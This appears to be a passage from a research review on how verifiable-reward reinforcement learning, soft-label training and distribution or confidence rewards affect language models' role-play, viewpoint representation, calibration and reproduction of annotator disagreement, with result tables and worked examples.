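Ordinary RLVR lowered role-play consistency by 0.13 points, and SFT lowered it by 0.66. The main results include no margin of error for these scores, so the small RLVR drop could be chance. SFT did not always do more harm than RLVR, however. A copy trained to imitate solutions by Qwen3-32B, itself an RLVR-trained model, scored 3.12, while one trained to imitate a larger Llama model scored 2.72.

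Adding personas to the RLVR prompts while keeping the same problems and reward raised the score by 0.35 points. The effect of a verifiable reward on role-play therefore depends on the training prompts.

### RLVR as a filter on styles

Oh and colleagues explain their results by treating RLVR as a filter on writing styles. Suppose the model picks a style s, such as formal or childlike, and then reasons in that style. Let π₀(s) be the share of responses in that style before training, and μ(s) the share of those responses that reach the correct answer. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible model uses each style in proportion to

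π₀(s) · [1 + (exp(1/β) − 1) · μ(s)]

The bracket is the average multiplier that the earlier formula for the trained distribution gives to responses in that style, before rescaling.

If a formal style and a childlike style start out equally common and produce correct answers 90% and 30% of the time, respectively, the formal style's share rises to 70% at β = 0.5 and never exceeds 75%, however small β becomes. The filter almost eliminates a style only if that style almost never produces a correct answer.

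The formula applies only to prompts used in training, so it can't show how training on mathematics affects how a model interprets hateful posts.

Persona prompts may help because they make unusual styles common during training. In ordinary RLVR, the model mainly practises its default styles, so a persona at test time may call for a style it has rarely used. This might explain why the model kept its ability to role-play, but not why its score rose above the original model's, since it was not rewarded for staying in character.

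Oh and colleagues also compared released models. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the RLVR-trained Qwen3-32B to solve problems as a kindergartener, and a third model judged which output was more childlike. It chose Llama's output in 50.2% of comparisons and Qwen's in 33.0%, with the rest tied. This is weaker evidence about RLVR than the controlled runs because the models come from different families and Qwen is four times as large.

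### From personas to viewpoints

Adopting a persona and representing an annotator's view both require a model to set aside its default way of responding. But PersonaGym's prompts specify whom to imitate, whereas a model predicting a label distribution usually has to work out which views exist and how common they are. The persona runs also rewarded the same answer under every persona. That suits arithmetic, where a carpenter and a mathematician should agree, but two annotators may reasonably disagree about how to label a post. Such training might teach a model to adjust its tone to a persona while keeping the same judgment.

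In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) used RLVR with the usual right-or-wrong reward on tasks where the correct answer depends on the viewpoint. In Value Kaleidoscope, the model decides whether a value (such as the right to life) supports an action (such as stealing food to feed orphans), opposes it, or does neither. In OpinionQA, the model predicts a demographic group's most common answer to a Pew survey question.

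| Model and dataset | Untrained, with chain of thought | SFT on answers alone | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Value Kaleidoscope | 62.4% | 77.1% | 81.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Value Kaleidoscope | 65.5% | 78.8% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, OpinionQA | 53.5% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, OpinionQA | 55.7% | 69.4% | 70.2% |

A reward with one right answer per prompt can improve how well a model represents different viewpoints if the prompt names the viewpoint. But it still discards disagreement within each group. If 60% of liberals and 60% of conservatives choose "yes", the reward favours "yes" for both groups, and combining the model's answers would suggest that everyone agrees.

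Zhang and colleagues also argue that RLVR encouraged the models to consider several perspectives. They read 20 of Llama's reasoning texts from which another model had failed to infer the final answer, and all 20 contained phrases such as "on the other hand". But they selected texts that were likely to be ambiguous, and they did not read comparable texts from Llama before RLVR. On the dataset they read from, the other model inferred the answer from 77.1% of texts before RLVR and 77.3% after, so Llama may have hedged just as much before RLVR.

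*Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) describes training models with GRPO to reproduce the policy positions of a single survey respondent or political party. The data contain only the final positions, so the model has to develop its own reasoning, and the paper reports that this works well only with a large dataset. Predictions for many individuals could be combined into a distribution that includes disagreement within groups.

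### Adding human demonstrations to the reward

Human examples can supply information that a check on each response leaves out. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) multiplied the usual reward by the probability that a person wrote the response, as estimated by a second model called a discriminator. The discriminator keeps training alongside the language model, so it learns to recognise whatever the language model overuses.

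In the story-writing experiment, a version of Llama-3.1-8B was first trained to imitate stories from Reddit. It was then trained by reinforcement learning with one of two rewards. The first was for writing a story that a language-model judge ranked above a human one, and the second was that reward multiplied by the discriminator's reward. A different judge, GPT-5.5, evaluated the results and labelled 200 stories from each model for 15 features, such as genre and pacing.

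With the ordinary reward, more than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. These stories also varied the least of any method's, and their mix of features was the furthest from that of human stories. With the discriminator, the mix was more varied and closer to the human one. Most of the improvement in quality remained. The share of wins against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, slightly below the result for the ordinary reward.

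A simplified case shows why this works. If tone were the only clue, an ideal discriminator would give an ominous story a probability of 0.10/(0.10 + 0.50), or about 0.17, of being human. Any other story would get 0.90/(0.90 + 0.50), or about 0.64. The model therefore gets more reward for writing fewer ominous stories, until its share of them matches people's. Even at the highest setting tested, a KL penalty left the stories further from human ones than the discriminator did.

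Damani and colleagues call the ordinary reward "verifiable", but in this experiment it is a language model's preference between two stories. The loss of variety is therefore better evidence about the effects of maximising a preference score than about the effects of rewarding correct answers. Variety was also measured across all 200 stories, so the results don't show whether the model would write varied stories for a single prompt. Similarly, a model could match how often annotators disagree overall without predicting which posts they disagree about.

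### Rewarding the right spread of answers

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, come closest to rewarding disagreement itself. They gave Qwen3-4B the demographic profile of a real respondent to a Pew survey and asked it to reason and answer as that person. One set of runs rewarded the model only for matching the respondent's actual answer. Another set, from the same SFT checkpoint, added a reward for matching the spread of answers in a group the respondent belonged to:

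distribution reward = share of the group who gave this answer − share of the model's recent answers for the group that were the same

If 60% of Republicans say "yes" but the model has recently answered "yes" for 90% of them, the reward is −0.3 for another "yes" and +0.3 for a "no". For answers on an ordered scale, a cumulative version of the reward also accounts for the distance between answers.

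The training data contain about 169,000 answers to 174 questions. Ma and colleagues tested the models on new respondents to those questions and on 65 new questions from the same survey panel. The table gives averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model. Divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human shares, so lower is better. Group correlation measures how well the model reproduces each group's differences from the population.

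| Method | Accuracy, new respondents | Divergence, new respondents | Divergence, new questions | Group correlation, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.9% | 0.169 | 0.120 | 0.231 |
| RLVR, accuracy only | 51.6% | 0.104 | 0.103 | 0.310 |
| RLVR, accuracy and distribution | 52.4% | 0.068 | 0.088 | 0.328 |
| Direct fitting to group shares | 47.2% | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.062 |

Adding the distribution reward reduced divergence by 34.5% for new respondents and 14.6% for new questions, with little change in accuracy. Divergence fell in all three pairs of runs. Even the accuracy-only runs ended closer to the survey than the untrained model did, though part of that improvement may come from the SFT stage both kinds of run shared.

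The reward for individual accuracy probably limits how closely the combined method can match people. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between the respondents in a group, 60% of whom say "yes". If the model says "yes" a share q of the time, another "yes" receives an average reward of 0.6 + (0.6 − q), and a "no" receives 0.4 + (0.4 − (1 − q)). These are equal when q is 0.7, so the model would settle at saying "yes" 70% of the time rather than 60%. For a group split 80/20, "yes" always receives the higher reward, so the model would never give the minority's answer. This calculation leaves out the KL penalty and the rescaling of rewards in GRPO.

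Fitting the group shares directly, without reinforcement learning or a chain of thought, produced much lower divergence, but the fitted model barely distinguished between groups. Predicting the overall shares for every respondent, without using demographics, produced a divergence of only 0.007 for new respondents. The direct method may be enough for a platform that only needs to know how divided people are, but not for one that needs to know who disagrees. The comparison with reinforcement learning is also less controlled than the one between the two rewards, because the starting model and the prompt differ.

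In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to the language a model uses to solve problems. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct to use five languages about equally. RLVR for correctness alone then concentrated its solutions in Chinese on GSM8K, in Spanish on harder mathematics problems and in Python on programming tasks. When they added a reward for using each language 20% of the time, the mix stayed close to that target, but accuracy was usually lower than with correctness alone. Across all their experiments, including those with a target that excluded two languages, accuracy was typically 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower.

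The target in these experiments was the same for every prompt and involved no human labels. A similar reward for annotation would need a separate target for each post, which developers could obtain only by collecting several votes on it. The method also can't recover an answer that has disappeared entirely, because the distribution reward has no effect when every response in a group uses the same language. In some runs, a language that should have been common fell below 2% of solutions.

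### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also keep giving one answer and learn to say how likely that answer is to be right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state an answer and a confidence c, with the reward

1 − (c − 1)² if the answer is correct, and −c² if it is wrong

One modified reward takes the usual reward for correctness and subtracts a squared-error penalty on the model's stated confidence. Under this reward, the best strategy is provably to give the answer most likely to be correct and state its true probability. The proof does not extend to every proper scoring rule. A logarithmic penalty, for example, has no upper limit, so a model could sometimes score better by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

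The training data consisted of 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require information from several paragraphs, with some of the relevant paragraphs removed. In the table below, the last two columns show average results on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
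| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR, correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On unfamiliar questions, ordinary RLVR made calibration worse than the base model's, while the confidence reward improved it. An automatic check computed both rewards. However, the RLVR model had never practised stating its confidence, so some of the difference may come from the other model's practice rather than from harm caused by the correctness reward.

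For annotation, the effect of this reward would depend on the answer key. For example, 60% of annotators might call a post hate speech. If the key is a randomly chosen annotator's vote, the best response is "hate speech, 60%", which matches the actual share. If the key is the majority label, the best response for a model that recognises the majority is "hate speech, 100%", so the reward would train the model to leave out the disagreement.

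*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the method to several answers, each with its own confidence, which is closer to a label distribution. On a medical dataset, models trained this way covered more of the plausible diagnoses than models trained to give single answers. Prompting a single-answer model for several answers worked much less well than training for them. But the correct sets of answers in these tests come from answer keys, not from disagreements between people.

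### Fitting annotators' votes directly

Soft-label training does not require designing a reward. It adjusts the model's probabilities to match the share of annotators who chose each label, usually by minimising the negative log-likelihood of their votes, the measure Binz and colleagues used.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, show that training on one randomly drawn vote at a time has the same objective on average as training on the full vote shares. A model trained to imitate these votes therefore does best by reproducing the split. If reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for matching a randomly drawn vote, the model does best by always giving the majority label, which ignores the disagreement.

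Singh and colleagues found that soft labels also helped small classifiers recognise which items divide people. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the classifier's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement rose from 0.130 to 0.284, which is still weak. Soft labels reduced divergence less for text (13% and 16%) than for images (32%). These three reductions average about 20%, but the paper's abstract gives an average of 32%.

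The gain may also come partly from hedging, where a model moves all its predictions towards the middle. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) studied sexism detection in several Arabic dialects. Training on soft labels or individual annotators' labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' labels when the annotators disagreed but further away when they agreed, as hedging would. The soft-label models were only slightly better than a simple baseline that counts words at ranking contested comments above unanimous ones.

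The main drawback of soft labels is that each item must be labelled repeatedly. The 3,113 ChaosNLI items required more than 311,000 labels. But soft labels still helped on a dataset of politeness ratings used by Singh and colleagues, which averages only 6.7 labels for each of 3,700 items, or about 25,000 in total.

A few votes per item may be enough to help. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained image classifiers on photographs that had each been labelled by about 50 people. The error below is the average negative log-likelihood of the human labels, so lower is better.

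| Training labels | Error |
|---|---|
| Majority of all votes | 0.728 |
| Shares from five votes per image | 0.586 |
| Five votes per image, used one at a time | 0.565 |
| Shares from all votes | 0.510 |

Training on five votes per image, about a tenth of the total, produced better predictions than training on the majority label from all the votes. Training on each vote separately worked slightly better than training on the share of votes for each label, perhaps because shares computed from five votes are unreliable. Contested posts may need more votes than photographs, since people mostly agree on how to label photographs.

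These classifiers are much simpler than large language models, but *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) reports that simple supervision with survey data also brought language models' predicted distributions closer to people's. The improvement held across datasets, models and methods of obtaining the distributions. The small models that Ni and colleagues fitted to vote shares are another example.

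### Whether the target matters more than verifiability

The experiments with confidence and survey rewards both compare verifiable rewards that have different targets. In both, the model trained only to match a single answer did worse at representing uncertainty or the spread of opinion. This is good evidence that what the reward measures makes a large difference, and that automatic checking alone does not cause the problem.

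Halpern and colleagues found a similar result for preference rewards. Their weighted set of reward models matched the share of annotators on each side better than the best possible single reward model that always picks one side. Their method doesn't require knowing which annotator cast which vote, but using the set requires a separate language model for each reward model.

None of these experiments varies both the training target and whether the reward is verifiable, so none can show that the target matters more. An experiment that did so could train copies of one checkpoint on the same annotated posts, with either the majority label or the share of annotators who chose each label as the target. For each target, an automatic check would score some copies and a learned reward model would score the others.

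These experiments also don't show whether training on mathematics changes how a model predicts disagreement. Oh and colleagues trained models on mathematics and tested them on role-play. Ma and colleagues trained models on survey data and tested their predictions of human answers. A direct test could take the checkpoints from the mathematics runs, ask each what share of annotators would choose each label on contested and unanimous posts, and measure distribution distance and variance correlation. Including the SFT runs would show whether SFT does more harm than RLVR on this task too.
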